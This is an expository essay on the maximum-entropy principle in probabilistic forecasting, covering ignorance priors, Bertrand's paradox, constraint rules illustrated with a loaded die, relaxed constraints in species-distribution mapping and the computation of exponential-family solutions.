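Jaynes's remedy was to ask which changes to a problem would leave an ignorant person's position exactly as it was. One of his examples concerns events that happen at random moments at an unknown rate λ. Two observers have watches that run at different speeds, so that one observer's rate is q times the other's. If both know nothing about the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge, and they must use the same function f. The two functions must also agree about the same physical events, which requires

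f(λ) = q f(qλ)

for every q. The only solution is f(λ) proportional to 1/λ. Under this rule a rate between 1 and 10 an hour is as probable as a rate between 10 and 100, because the density is uniform on a logarithmic scale. Similar reasoning gives a uniform density for a quantity whose zero point is arbitrary, such as a position, and the 1/x form for a quantity whose unit is arbitrary, such as a size.

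If the forecaster knows nothing about the scale of the box, the 1/x rule gives the same forecast for side and volume. The logarithm of the volume is three times the logarithm of the side, so a density that is uniform in one is uniform in the other. But the rule gives infinite weight to sizes near zero, so the forecaster has to name a smallest possible box. If the smallest side is 10 centimetres, the probability of a side below half a metre is 0.70. If it is 1 centimetre, the probability is 0.85. Jaynes saw such infinities as a sign that complete ignorance is an idealisation, because anyone with a practical problem knows something about the scale. That is true of boxes, but here a vague judgement about the smallest one changes the forecast by 15 percentage points.

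Ignorance can also be hard to define. For the unknown probability θ that an experiment succeeds, Laplace used a uniform density, while Jaynes derived one proportional to 1/(θ(1−θ)), which is heavily concentrated near 0 and 1. A chemist who finds that one sample of an unlabelled compound dissolves in water will expect every other sample to dissolve. Laplace's density gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample dissolves, whereas Jaynes's makes it virtually certain. Jaynes accepted that Laplace's choice is correct for someone who already knows that both results are possible. The difference shrinks as data accumulate. After 700 successes in 1,000 trials, the two densities give probabilities of 0.6996 and 0.7000 that the next trial succeeds.

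### Bertrand's paradox

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed the best-known test of such arguments in the late 1880s. If someone draws a chord at random in a circle, what is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle?

The side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than the side if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. If the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, the probability is 1/2. If the midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle, the probability is 1/4, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area. The third method fixes one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and makes the other end uniform around the circumference. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if it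 ends in the arc opposite the fixed corner, so the probability is 1/3.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, proposed a single answer. He pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor, and noted that Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's size or position. If the question has a definite answer, it cannot depend on them. Requiring the same distribution of chords on a smaller concentric circle rules out the method that gives 1/3. It leaves a family of distributions in which the probability that the midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre is (r/R)^q, where R is the radius and q is any positive number. Choosing the distance uniformly gives q = 1, and choosing the midpoint uniformly gives q = 2. Requiring the same distribution on a circle shifted slightly to one side leaves only q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

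Jaynes and Charles Tyler also tested the prediction by standing and tossing broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor. The lengths of the chords from 128 successful tosses matched it closely. Jaynes argued that any other distribution of straws would look different on neighbouring circles, and a person who can barely hit a circle can't arrange that. This convincingly explains the tossed straws, but chords chosen in other ways can behave differently. A person who spins a pointer twice to choose two points on the circumference needs no skill either, and will get a long chord a third of the time. Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, concludes that the original question is vague and that each clearly stated version has its own consistent answer. Rowbottom (2013), in *Bertrand's Paradox Revisited*, argues that none of Bertrand's three methods considers all the possible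 chords.

Shackel and Rowbottom point out that Jaynes's paper, despite its reputation, relies on symmetry alone and never calculates an entropy. They argue that maximum entropy cannot choose among the possible distributions of chords, because chords are sets of points and have no natural measure of their own. Defining a density requires first pairing the chords with numbers or points, which can be done in infinitely many ways. Depending on the pairing, the probability of the longer chord can take any value from 0 to 1.

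Taking the highest entropy over all these distributions fails because the entropies have no upper limit. Infinitely many distributions tie for the highest entropy, and Shackel and Rowbottom prove that they cannot all agree. For any tied distribution that favours the longer chord, another swaps the probabilities of longer and shorter chords, so they could agree only if the longer chord always had probability 1/2. The same argument applies to any other division of the chords, so chords shorter than half the triangle's side would also need probability 1/2, as would chords between half the side and the full side. Together these are all the chords that are not longer, which would then have probability 1 instead of 1/2. Shackel and Rowbottom call this a new paradox, though it works equally well as the last step in a proof that the tied distributions disagree. Excluding the unlimited entropies brings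 back the original paradox, because the uniform distributions behind Bertrand's answers then all have maximal entropy.

A defender of Jaynes would object that entropies calculated with different pairings are not comparable. Even a change of units alters the integral −∫ p log p dx. If the side of a box is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre, the integral is 0 nats in metres and 4.6 nats in centimetres. Relative entropy from one fixed measure avoids this, but Shackel and Rowbottom correctly reply that it requires a starting distribution, and the lack of one is the whole problem. Symmetry can supply the starting distribution when a physical process, such as clumsy tossing, has known indifferences. Without such a process, the entropy formula cannot supply one.

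Jaynes doubted that symmetry could determine a distribution in every problem. One of his examples was a mixture of wine and water that is at least half wine, where the problem is to find the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If the proportion of wine is uniform, the answer is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniform, the answer is 1/3. He suspected that the question leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the resulting symmetries. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, a chapter of his posthumous book, he called the translation of prior information into probabilities the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

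### Choosing a list in practice

The safest starting point is a set of outcomes that the forecaster has a reason to treat alike, such as the faces of a cube or the cards in a shuffled deck. If the decision needs a coarser set, the forecaster can add up the probabilities afterwards. Anyone who later splits an outcome should divide its reference probability among the new cases.

For numerical quantities, the reference distribution should reflect how the quantity behaves, not how it was recorded. If a survey uses inflation ranges of 0 to 1%, 1 to 2% and 2 to 4%, equal reference probabilities give the last range one third. If the forecaster has no reason to favour any part of the scale, probabilities proportional to width are more sensible, and they give the last range one half. For a positive quantity of unknown order of magnitude, a distribution that is uniform on a logarithmic scale is usually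 better, with the upper and lower limits stated because the answer depends on them.

Where no argument settles the choice, the forecaster can repeat the calculation with each list a reasonable critic might propose. The next table shows the results for the loaded die with an average of 4.5. The twelve-case list is Seidenfeld's fourteen-case list without the two cases that are ruled out when two side faces are always in view.

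| Top face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Twelve cases | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.137 | 0.159 | 0.275 | 0.318 |
| Fourteen cases | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.159 | 0.135 | 0.259 | 0.331 |

If the six-outcome probabilities are correct, a forecaster who uses the fourteen-case ones scores on average only 0.025 bits per throw worse under the logarithmic score. But the fair odds against a 1 differ widely, at about 17 to 1 on the six-outcome list and 30 to 1 on the fourteen-case list. The probability of a 5 or a 6 is 0.59 on all three lists. The forecaster should therefore check the particular probabilities that the decision uses. When only the one average is known, anyone quoting odds on a 1 should either give a range or state the reference distribution. Further facts about the faces would narrow the gaps, and five independent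 averages would fix all six probabilities whatever the list.

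## Turning evidence into constraints

After defining the possible outcomes and choosing the reference distribution, the forecaster has to express the evidence as constraints. For the loaded die, this means turning a report about past throws into a condition on the probabilities for the next throw.

### Three kinds of information

Sometimes the forecaster knows the expected value itself. If a manufacturer programs a slot machine to pay back 90 cents per dollar on average, a player who reads the specification knows the expected payout without watching any spins. Cheeseman and Stutz, in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, group such facts with logical requirements, physical laws and assumptions. These fix a constraint by definition, so it has no sampling error.

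A player who averages the payouts from 200 spins has a sample average, which would have come out differently on another evening. In *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Foley and Scharfenaker (2024) distinguish such averages from expected values. On their account, information about expected values restricts which distributions the forecaster considers, and observations change how probable each of those distributions is. Drawing one red ball from an urn rules out every urn without red balls, but it doesn't determine the proportion of red.

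Jaynes made the same distinction in 1979, in a passage that Foley and Scharfenaker quote. A statement that a distribution has mean 4.5 can serve as a constraint, but a forecaster can't condition on it because it doesn't describe an event. An observed average does describe an event, so a forecaster can condition on it but can't use it as a constraint. Jaynes added that in large samples both methods lead to the same distribution. This is presumably why, in his 1968 crystal example, he felt free to take the figure of 0.3 from the average "in many previous instances" and use it as the expected value for future ones.

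An expert's judgement has to be translated before it can be used. The same 1968 paper accepts that an engineer's opinion about a machine's reliability is as good as evidence from a random experiment if it rests on calculations of stress and wear, but recommends that the analyst use the calculations instead of the opinion. When the calculations are unavailable, the forecaster has to find out what the expert's number means. The maximum-entropy forecast for the loaded die has a mean of 4.5, a median of 5 and a most probable value of 6, so an expert with that forecast could honestly give any of the three as a "best guess". Some judgements are about probabilities instead of averages. Laplace offered odds of 11,000 to 1 that his estimate of Saturn's mass was within 1% of the truth. Once we know exactly what he meant, we can write this as a constraint that gives the interval a probability of 0.9999.

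### The constraint rule

Most people who apply maximum entropy to data require the expected value to equal the sample average. This practice, usually called the constraint rule, does not account for sample size.

The standard error of an average is its typical distance from the true mean. For a fair die it is 1.71 divided by the square root of the number of throws. After ten throws it is 0.54, so an average of 4.5 lies 1.85 standard errors above the fair die's mean of 3.5. A fair die averages 4.5 or more in about one in 26 sets of ten throws. After 10,000 throws the standard error is 0.017, and an average of 4.5 lies 58.6 standard errors above 3.5, too far for chance to explain. The constraint rule gives the same distribution in both cases, with a probability of 0.347 for a six.

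Porta Mana (2009), in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, applies the rule to even smaller samples. If someone throws a die once and gets a six, the average is 6, and the rule makes another six certain. If the average of a single throw is 5, the throw must have been a five, but the maximum-entropy distribution gives a probability of 0.478 to a six and only 0.255 to a five. A single throw cannot average 3.5, yet for that value the rule still returns the distribution of a fair die.

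Porta Mana compares these answers with forecasts that start from a probability distribution over possible dice and update it on the average. One such forecast starts by treating all possible sets of six probabilities as equally likely. For six throws that average 5, it gives the next throw a 0.30 chance of being a six, against 0.478 under the constraint rule. Porta Mana finds the rule's forecasts for a new throw too concentrated even after twelve throws, and reasonable only after very many. He admits that such verdicts are partly a matter of taste, though taste has little bearing on the case of the single six.

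### Jaynes's defence and its critics

Jaynes defended the rule in the late 1970s with an argument from likelihood. In each maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean, every face is r times as probable as the face one spot lower, where r depends on the mean. If the die really has probabilities of this form, the probability of a particular sequence of n throws with S spots in total is

r^S / (r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵ + r⁶)^n

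Taking the logarithm of the sequence's probability and setting its slope with respect to r to zero shows that the sequence is most probable when the expected value equals the sample average, S/n. The constraint rule therefore picks the member of the family that best fits the data. For an average of 4.5, the best r is 1.45 regardless of the number of throws.

Jos Uffink found Jaynes's case for the rule unsatisfactory. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) points out that the information available in practice consists of data, and that users can build constraints from data in various ways, which lead to very different probabilities. For example, a forecaster could add one imaginary throw of each face to the sample before averaging. This gives the expected value that follows from treating all possible sets of six probabilities as equally likely before the throws.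 Ten throws with an average of 4.5 total 45 spots, and the six imaginary throws add 21, so the new average is 66/16, or 4.125. Maximising entropy with that mean gives a six a probability of 0.270 instead of 0.347. After 10,000 throws the two rules agree to three decimal places. Uffink also argues that whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayes's rule depends crucially on the choice of constraint rule.

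Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, writes as a defender of maximum entropy but calls Jaynes's conclusion "doubly wrong". One fault is that the argument assumes the average number of spots is the right thing to constrain. The other is that it leaves out whatever the forecaster believed about r before the throws. With that belief included, the most probable value of r satisfies

expected value = sample average + (1/n) × (slope of the log prior at log r)

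where the log prior is the logarithm of the forecaster's earlier probability density for log r. Suppose the forecaster doubts that anyone can load a die heavily, and expresses this as a bell curve for log r, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. After ten throws with an average of 4.5, the most probable expected value is 4.14. After 10,000 throws it is 4.499. The correction shrinks in proportion to the number of throws, so the constraint rule is a good approximation for large samples and a poor one for small samples.

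### Letting the mean lie within a margin

A forecaster who doesn't want to specify a prior for r can require only that the expected value lie within some margin of the sample average. The forecaster then chooses the highest-entropy distribution that meets this requirement. The table uses a margin of two standard errors, calculated for a fair die, around a sample average of 4.5.

| Throws | Standard error | Gap between 4.5 and 3.5, in standard errors | Lowest mean allowed | Probability of 1 | Probability of 6 |
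|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.540 | 1.85 | 3.42 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.171 | 5.86 | 4.16 | 0.086 | 0.276 |
| 1,000 | 0.054 | 18.5 | 4.39 | 0.064 | 0.324 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 58.6 | 4.47 | 0.057 | 0.340 |
| Any number, constraint rule | | | 4.50 | 0.054 | 0.347 |

At ten throws the permitted range includes 3.5, so the maximum-entropy answer is the fair die. The same is true after a single six, because one throw has a standard error of 1.71 and the range extends down to 2.58.

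The width of the margin is a judgement. Calculating the standard error from the maximum-entropy distribution with mean 4.5, which is less spread out than a fair die, gives 0.48 for ten throws. The lowest mean allowed is then 3.54, and the forecast is very slightly loaded. Relaxing the constraint also has a drawback. When the range excludes the fair die's mean, the forecast's mean is always at the edge of the range nearest to it. After 100 throws the forecast therefore has a mean of 4.16, although the best single estimate is about 4.5. If the constraint rule's forecast is exactly right, the relaxed forecast loses 0.033 bits per throw under the logarithmic score.

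The possible losses are larger with ten throws. If the die is fair, a forecaster who follows the constraint rule loses 0.278 bits per throw. If the die really has the maximum-entropy probabilities for a mean of 4.5, a forecaster who goes back to fair-die probabilities loses 0.257 bits per throw. These losses are about equal, so the margin is the better choice only if loaded dice are fairly uncommon.

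Foley and Scharfenaker relax constraints more smoothly. They point out that exact constraints can over-determine a problem, so they allow the model's predictions to miss by a stated average amount. Each candidate distribution gets a score that rises with its entropy and falls as it misses the constraint by more. This score sets the candidate's prior probability, which the observed data then update through Bayes's rule. A candidate just outside the preferred range becomes less probable but is not ruled out.

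A single distribution doesn't show how uncertain the average was. Cheeseman and Stutz instead describe the unknown mean by a probability density that narrows as the sample grows. They then calculate the maximum-entropy probabilities for each possible mean, which gives a density for each face's probability. For the loaded die after ten throws, means within one standard error of 4.5 run from 3.96 to 5.04, and the probability of a six runs from 0.24 to 0.49. After 10,000 throws, the probability of a six runs only from 0.344 to 0.351.

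Jaynes had dismissed this approach as ad hoc, preferring to add a further constraint on the variance of the uncertain mean. Cheeseman and Stutz reply that this cannot work, because the maximum-entropy calculation needs constraints on the die's own probabilities, and Jaynes's constraint is on the possible values of the mean. This seems right, and even if the constraint could be used, it would give only a single set of probabilities. They also warn that their densities assume the list of constraints is complete. If the die has a peculiarity that the list omits, even a narrow density can be centred on the wrong values.

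### Which averages to constrain

A forecaster who is told only the average of 4.5 has to use that average, but one who has the individual results must choose which averages to use. Suppose ten throws showed 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6, which average 4.5. The table applies the constraint rule to four different choices and gives the maximum-entropy distribution for each.

| Constrained quantity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
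|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of spots | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Share of throws showing 1 or 2 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Share of even throws | 0.100 | 0.233 | 0.100 | 0.233 | 0.100 | 0.233 |
| Frequency of every face | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.300 |

All four rows are consistent with the same ten throws. A contributor to *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, an online forum discussion, gives a similar example and concludes that the method moves the subjective choice from the prior to the statistics. The contributor adds that in thermodynamics this choice follows from physical theory, which singles out the energy.

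A sufficient statistic is a summary that contains all the information in a sample about a model's unknown quantities. In Jaynes's family, the probability of a sequence depends only on the number of throws and the total number of spots, so those two numbers are sufficient. A particular sequence of 5,000 fours and 5,000 fives therefore has the same probability as one of 3,000 ones and 7,000 sixes. Constraining only the average means assuming that the difference between these two records is irrelevant to the next throw, but nobody who saw the first record, which contains no sixes, would give a six a probability of 0.347.

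In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, Shalizi uses this point to argue against maximum entropy as a general method for analyzing data. An analyst can always reduce independent observations to their frequencies without losing information, he argues, but any further reduction assumes something about the true distribution. Using all the frequencies as constraints avoids that assumption but makes the method pointless, because it only returns the observed frequencies. The last row of the table shows this case, where a throw of 1 has probability zero based on just ten throws.

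His other complaint is that the solution always has an exponential form, whichever averages the analyst constrains, and many distributions met in practice don't. The constant ratio between neighbouring faces is a special case of this form. An analyst can obtain almost any distribution by constraining the average of its own logarithm, but that requires knowing the answer beforehand and generally gives the wrong family of distributions. Shalizi also thinks the constraint rule seems plausible because people have in mind distributions with one sharp peak, where the mean is close to the most probable value. He reports that exponential models of random networks often have two peaks, with a very improbable mean between them. The fitted model then matches the observed average but would almost never produce the observed network.

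Relaxed constraints solve part of this problem. An analyst can allow a margin of two standard errors on either side of each of the six observed frequencies. After ten throws each margin is 0.24, so every frequency in the table's last row is compatible with one-sixth, and the answer is the fair die. After 10,000 throws the margins are less than 0.008, and the answer stays close to the observed frequencies whatever their shape. A forecaster with six outcomes and plenty of throws therefore does not need to choose among averages, and the exponential form does no harm. The analyst still has to pick some summaries when there are thousands of possible outcomes and a few hundred observations, because most outcomes will never have occurred. With a thousand summaries, about 45 will fall more than two standard errors from the reference distribution's values by chance alone, so the margins have to be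 wider.

Caticha accepts that data alone do not determine which summary to use as a constraint. From a list of observations, one can calculate the average of the observations, their squares, their cubes or any other function of them. Maximum entropy gives no answer without separate knowledge that a particular average is relevant to the question. A physicist who knows that a gas is in thermal equilibrium knows that its expected energy is relevant, even before measuring it, and can estimate its value from data afterwards. Relevance depends on the question, so the expected energy is enough to predict the gas's temperature but does not help locate a particular molecule.

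Caticha uses this distinction to resolve a paradox that Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised in 1971. If we know nothing about a die with faces numbered 1 to 3, each face has probability 1/3. But we could also reason that the mean must lie between 1 and 3, find the maximum-entropy distribution for each possible mean, and average these distributions with equal weights. The middle face then has probability 0.236, although we have learned nothing new. The second calculation depends on the assumption that the mean of the face numbers matters. If we relabel the faces 2, 3 and 1, the same reasoning makes a different face less probable. Someone with no information about the die has no reason to prefer one labelling and should impose no constraint on the mean.

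Caticha defends the mathematics well but concedes much of what Shalizi says about practice. Outside physics, people seldom have a theory that identifies the relevant average. Caticha also allows for cases where people know an average but not whether it is relevant, and offers no guarantee that the forecast will then be good.

Still, a forecaster often knows something that helps in choosing which averages to constrain. The choice may depend on the decision. Someone who wins a dollar for every spot on the next throw needs the mean, while someone who bets on sixes should constrain the frequency of sixes, which is 0.30 in the ten throws above. Knowing how the object works may also help. Jaynes, for example, used the physical imperfections of a die to explain a long record of throws by the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf. The forecaster can then use data not yet used to check whether an important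 average is missing.

### Relaxed constraints in species mapping

Ecologists use relaxed constraints on a large scale. Museums hold millions of records of where collectors found a plant or animal, but hardly any of where they looked and found none. In 2006 Steven Phillips, Robert Anderson and Robert Schapire introduced Maxent, a method that predicts a species' range from such records. The outcomes are the cells of a map grid, and the reference distribution gives every cell the same probability. The constraints require the expected value of each environmental variable, such as rainfall or temperature, to be close to its average over the cells where collectors found the species. Squares, products and other functions of these variables can supply further constraints, often far more than a few dozen records could support if each had to hold exactly. Maxent therefore allows each average a margin,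 which later versions of the software set in proportion to the average's estimated standard error. If an average agrees with the reference distribution to within its margin, it may have no effect on the map.

Phillips and colleagues tested Maxent on a South and Central American sloth and a small mountain rodent. They fitted it to ten random subsets of each species' records, tested it on the remaining records, and compared it with GARP, a widely used program that searches for rules describing suitable habitat. They scored each map by how often it ranked a place with the species above a randomly chosen place. Guessing would score one half. Maxent's score was almost always higher than GARP's.

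Jane Elith and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, also published in 2006, with 16 methods and 226 species from six regions of the world. They fitted every method to presence-only records, then checked the maps against separate surveys that also recorded absences. This is a harder test than holding back some of the museum records, because those reflect the same collecting habits as the records used for fitting. The newer methods, including Maxent, consistently did better than established ones such as GARP.

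Roozbeh Valavi and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in 2022, using 225 of the species and including newer methods. A combination of several carefully tuned models performed best. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, came second once it was adjusted for having few presences and many background points. Maxent was still among the best methods sixteen years after its introduction.

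These comparisons are good evidence that many weak constraints with margins can work on small, messy samples. But they test whole programs, so they don't show how much of Maxent's success comes from the margins rather than its choice of environmental variables. They also mainly measure whether a map ranks places correctly, which it can do even if its probabilities are wrong. The margins allow only for sampling error. If collectors work mostly near roads, the average rainfall at the recorded sites partly reflects rainfall near roads, and collecting more records in the same way will narrow the margin around the wrong value.

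## Computing the maximum-entropy distribution

Once the outcomes, the reference distribution and the constraints are settled, the forecaster has to compute the probabilities. For the loaded die, this means solving for one unknown, a weight on the number of spots, instead of six probabilities.

### Why the probabilities are exponential

Suppose someone already has the best distribution for the die and tries to improve it. Taking a little probability from face 2 and giving half of it to face 1 and half to face 3 changes neither the total nor the mean. If the distribution really is the best one, neither this change nor its reverse can raise the entropy. A small addition to p raises −p log p at a rate of −log p − 1, so the gains and losses balance only if

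log p₁ + log p₃ = 2 log p₂

This makes p₃/p₂ equal to p₂/p₁. The same argument applies to any three neighbouring faces, so the probability of each face is a fixed multiple of the one before.

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the corresponding result for any constraint on an expected value. Let qᵢ be the reference probability of outcome i, fᵢ the value of the constrained quantity there (for the die, the number of spots) and F the required mean. The forecaster attaches one multiplier, μ, to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 and another, λ, to the condition on the mean. Setting the slope with respect to each probability to zero gives

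−log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − 1 − μ + λfᵢ = 0

and therefore

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(λfᵢ) / Z, where Z = q₁ exp(λf₁) + q₂ exp(λf₂) + …

Dividing by the sum Z, which physicists call the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each further constraint adds the product of its own weight and quantity to the exponent. Statisticians call a set of distributions with this form an exponential family.

A zero slope does not by itself prove that the result is a maximum, but *From Physics to Statistics* (Strimmer, 2026) gives a short proof that needs no calculus. If the reference probabilities are equal, we can leave them out of the formula, and the logarithmic penalty for outcome i under the forecast p is log Z − λfᵢ. If the outcomes follow any distribution s with mean F, the average penalty is log Z − λF. When s is p, this average is the entropy of p. The average penalty is never lower than the entropy of s and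 equals it only when s is p, so every other distribution with mean F has lower entropy than p.

### Finding the weight for the die

For the die, with the reference probabilities left out,

Z = e^λ + e^(2λ) + e^(3λ) + e^(4λ) + e^(5λ) + e^(6λ)

The slope of log Z with respect to λ is the mean of the distribution, and the curvature of log Z is the variance. The right λ therefore makes the slope 4.5, which is the same as minimizing log Z − 4.5λ. Because a variance cannot be negative, this function is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. McKinley, Michelen and Perkins (2020), in *Maximum entropy and integer partitions*, use the same step, called passing to the dual problem. It leaves one unknown for each constraint instead of one for each outcome, so a problem with a million outcomes and three constraints has only three unknowns.

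No formula gives the weight directly, but Newton's method finds it quickly. The search starts from a weight of zero, which is the fair die, and repeats the step

new weight = old weight + (4.5 − current mean) / current variance

| Step | Weight | Mean | Variance | log Z − 4.5 × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3.5000 | 2.917 | 1.7918 |
| 1 | 0.3429 | 4.4341 | 2.375 | 1.6145 |
| 2 | 0.3706 | 4.4990 | 2.299 | 1.6136 |
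| 3 | 0.3710 | 4.5000 | 2.298 | 1.6136 |

Each face is e^0.3710, or 1.449, times as probable as the face one lower. The normalizing constant Z is 26.66, so the probability of a 1 is 1.449/26.66 = 0.054 and the probability of a 6 is 1.449⁶/26.66 = 0.347. *Maximum Entropy Distributions*, an online tutorial, writes the exponent with a minus sign, so its weight for the die is −0.3710.

By Strimmer's argument, every number in the last column is an upper limit on the entropy of any distribution with mean 4.5. After one step, the forecaster knows that the maximum entropy is at most 1.6145 nats. At the right weight, the limit equals the maximum entropy.

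Plain Newton's method can fail from a poor starting point. If the search starts at a weight of 2, the die usually shows a 6, the variance is only 0.18, and the first step takes the weight to −5.4. The variance is even smaller there, so the next step takes the weight to 786. The usual remedy is to keep halving any step that raises log Z − 4.5λ until the step lowers it.

The weight also measures how much the constraint reduces the maximum entropy. A small increase in the required mean lowers the maximum by about λ times the increase. If the reported average had been 4.6, the maximum would have been about 0.04 nats lower. A constraint with a weight of zero does not lower the maximum at all. Jaynes pointed out that adding a fact that the distribution already implies gives that fact a weight of zero and leaves the forecast unchanged. For the die, one such fact would be that the probability of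 a six is 0.347. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to check beforehand whether the pieces of information overlap.

### Standard cases

For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums. Many familiar distributions maximize entropy for simple states of knowledge. Most of the cases below are in *Maximum Entropy Distributions*, and the gamma distribution is among Strimmer's examples.

| What the forecaster knows | Maximum-entropy distribution |
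|---|---|
| The quantity lies between two limits | Uniform |
| It lies between two limits and has stated percentiles | Uniform within each interval between percentiles |
| It is a count (0, 1, 2, …) with a known mean | Geometric |
| It is positive and has a known mean | Exponential |
| It is positive, with a known mean and a known mean logarithm | Gamma |
| It is positive, and its logarithm has a known mean and variance | Lognormal |
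| It can take any value and has a known mean and variance | Normal |
| It can take any value, with a known average distance from a known centre | Laplace (an exponential decline on both sides) |

The exponential case takes three lines to derive. With a uniform reference, the density must be e^(λx)/Z for x above zero. The integral of e^(λx) from zero upwards is finite only if λ is negative, and then Z = −1/λ. The slope of log Z is −1/λ, which has to equal the known mean m, so λ = −1/m and the density is

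p(x) = (1/m) e^(−x/m)

All the entries in the table assume a uniform reference distribution, and another reference can change the answer greatly. Strimmer's examples include the Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent events in a fixed period. It has the same constraint as the geometric distribution, a known mean, but its reference weight for a count of x is 1/x!. The factorial appears when the forecaster divides the period into many short slots and gives equal weight to every pattern of events over the slots, instead of to every count. With a mean of three events, the probability of no events is 0.25 under the geometric distribution and 0.050 under the Poisson, and the probability of ten or more is 0.056 under the geometric and 0.001 under the Poisson.

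### A waiting time and a set of percentiles

Suppose a forecaster knows only that the average wait for a permit is 10 days. The maximum-entropy distribution is exponential, and the probability of waiting longer than t days is e^(−t/10). For 30 days this is e^(−3), or about 5%. The distribution's median is 6.9 days.

If the forecaster also learns that the standard deviation is 3 days, the exponent gains a term in x², and the maximum-entropy distribution is a normal curve cut off at zero. The chance of waiting more than 30 days falls from 5% to about one in 70 billion. The table also shows a standard deviation of 6 days. The table's last column gives the highest probability of a wait of 30 days or more under any distribution that fits the stated facts.

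| Known facts | Over 15 days | Over 20 days | Over 30 days | Highest possible, 30 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 10 | 0.223 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.333 |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 6 | 0.204 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.083 |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 3 | 0.048 | 0.0004 | 0.00000000001 | 0.022 |

A wait that lasts 30 days with probability 2.2% and 9.55 days otherwise also has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The facts in the last row are therefore consistent with a one-in-45 chance of a very long wait, but the maximum-entropy distribution makes such a wait practically impossible. If the long wait happens, the forecaster's logarithmic penalty is 36 bits, compared with 4.3 bits for someone who used the mean alone. The calculation is correct, but a forecaster who cares about long waits should not use the standard deviation to set their probability. A direct estimate of how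 often waits exceed 30 days would be a much better constraint.

Percentiles are often easier to get from an expert than a mean or a variance. Suppose an expert on local elections puts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for turnout at 20%, 40% and 70%. Each percentile fixes the probability of an interval, which is the expected value of a function equal to 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. The exponent is therefore constant between one percentile and the next, so the density is flat there.

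| Turnout | Probability | Width | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.0050 |
| 20 to 40 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.0200 |
| 40 to 70 | 0.40 | 30 | 0.0133 |
| 70 to 100 | 0.10 | 30 | 0.0033 |

The probability of turnout above 80% is 20 × 0.0033, or 0.067, and the mean is 43.5%. The density falls by a factor of four at exactly 70, although no expert believes that 69% is four times as likely as 71%. This matters mainly for the probability of a narrow range near a percentile. The result also depends on the upper limit, which is 100% for turnout but usually a guess for a price. With the same percentiles and a limit of 1,000, the probability of exceeding 80 rises to 0.099. Without an upper limit, no maximum-entropy distribution exists, because spreading the top tenth over a longer range always raises the entropy.

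### When there is no solution

Garbaczewski (2007), in *Information functionals and the notion of (un)certainty*, states that a quantity on a finite range has exactly one maximum-entropy density for any possible set of moments (the averages of x, x² and so on). The calculation can fail if the constraints conflict or the range is infinite.

Conflicts easily arise when figures come from different samples. If one report puts a die's average at 4.5 and another puts the share of sixes at 0.8, no distribution fits both, because 80% sixes already forces the average up to at least 5. Jaynes noted that the equations for the weights then have no real solution. In a numerical search, the weights grow without settling. The upper limit on the entropy gives a clearer test, because a die's entropy cannot be negative. For a die with a required average of 6.5, the limit log Z − 6.5λ is already −0.04 at a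 weight of λ = 1, so no such distribution exists.

*On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution* notes that it is often hard to verify that a solution exists, partly because estimated moments contain errors. It replaces the exact moment values with upper or lower limits, like the margins that ecologists use, and gives conditions that guarantee a solution. Each weight can then have only one sign. For example, a lower limit on the average of a die can push probability towards the high faces but never towards the low ones.

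A quantity that can take any value, positive or negative, has no maximum-entropy distribution if the forecaster knows only its mean. A normal distribution with mean zero has an entropy of 1.42 nats if its standard deviation is 1, 3.72 if it is 10 and 6.02 if it is 100, and the entropy grows without limit as the standard deviation increases. Z is infinite for every weight. A numerical calculation can hide this failure because it has to cut the range off somewhere, and it then returns a uniform distribution between the cut-offs. The forecaster should therefore widen the range and run the calculation again. If the answer changes, it depends on the cut-offs.

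Less obviously, no maximum-entropy distribution with a given mean and standard deviation exists for a positive quantity whose standard deviation is greater than its mean. This case is common, since a few very large values are enough to produce it. Garbaczewski gives the condition for a solution as a mean square of at most twice the squared mean, which is equivalent to a standard deviation no greater than the mean. The density has to be proportional to exp(λ₁x + λ₂x²), and Z is infinite if λ₂ is positive. A λ₂ of zero gives the exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, and a negative λ₂ gives a standard deviation smaller than the mean, so no choice of weights makes it larger. McKinley and colleagues give the example of a mean of 1 and a mean square of 3, where the entropy has a least upper bound that no density reaches.

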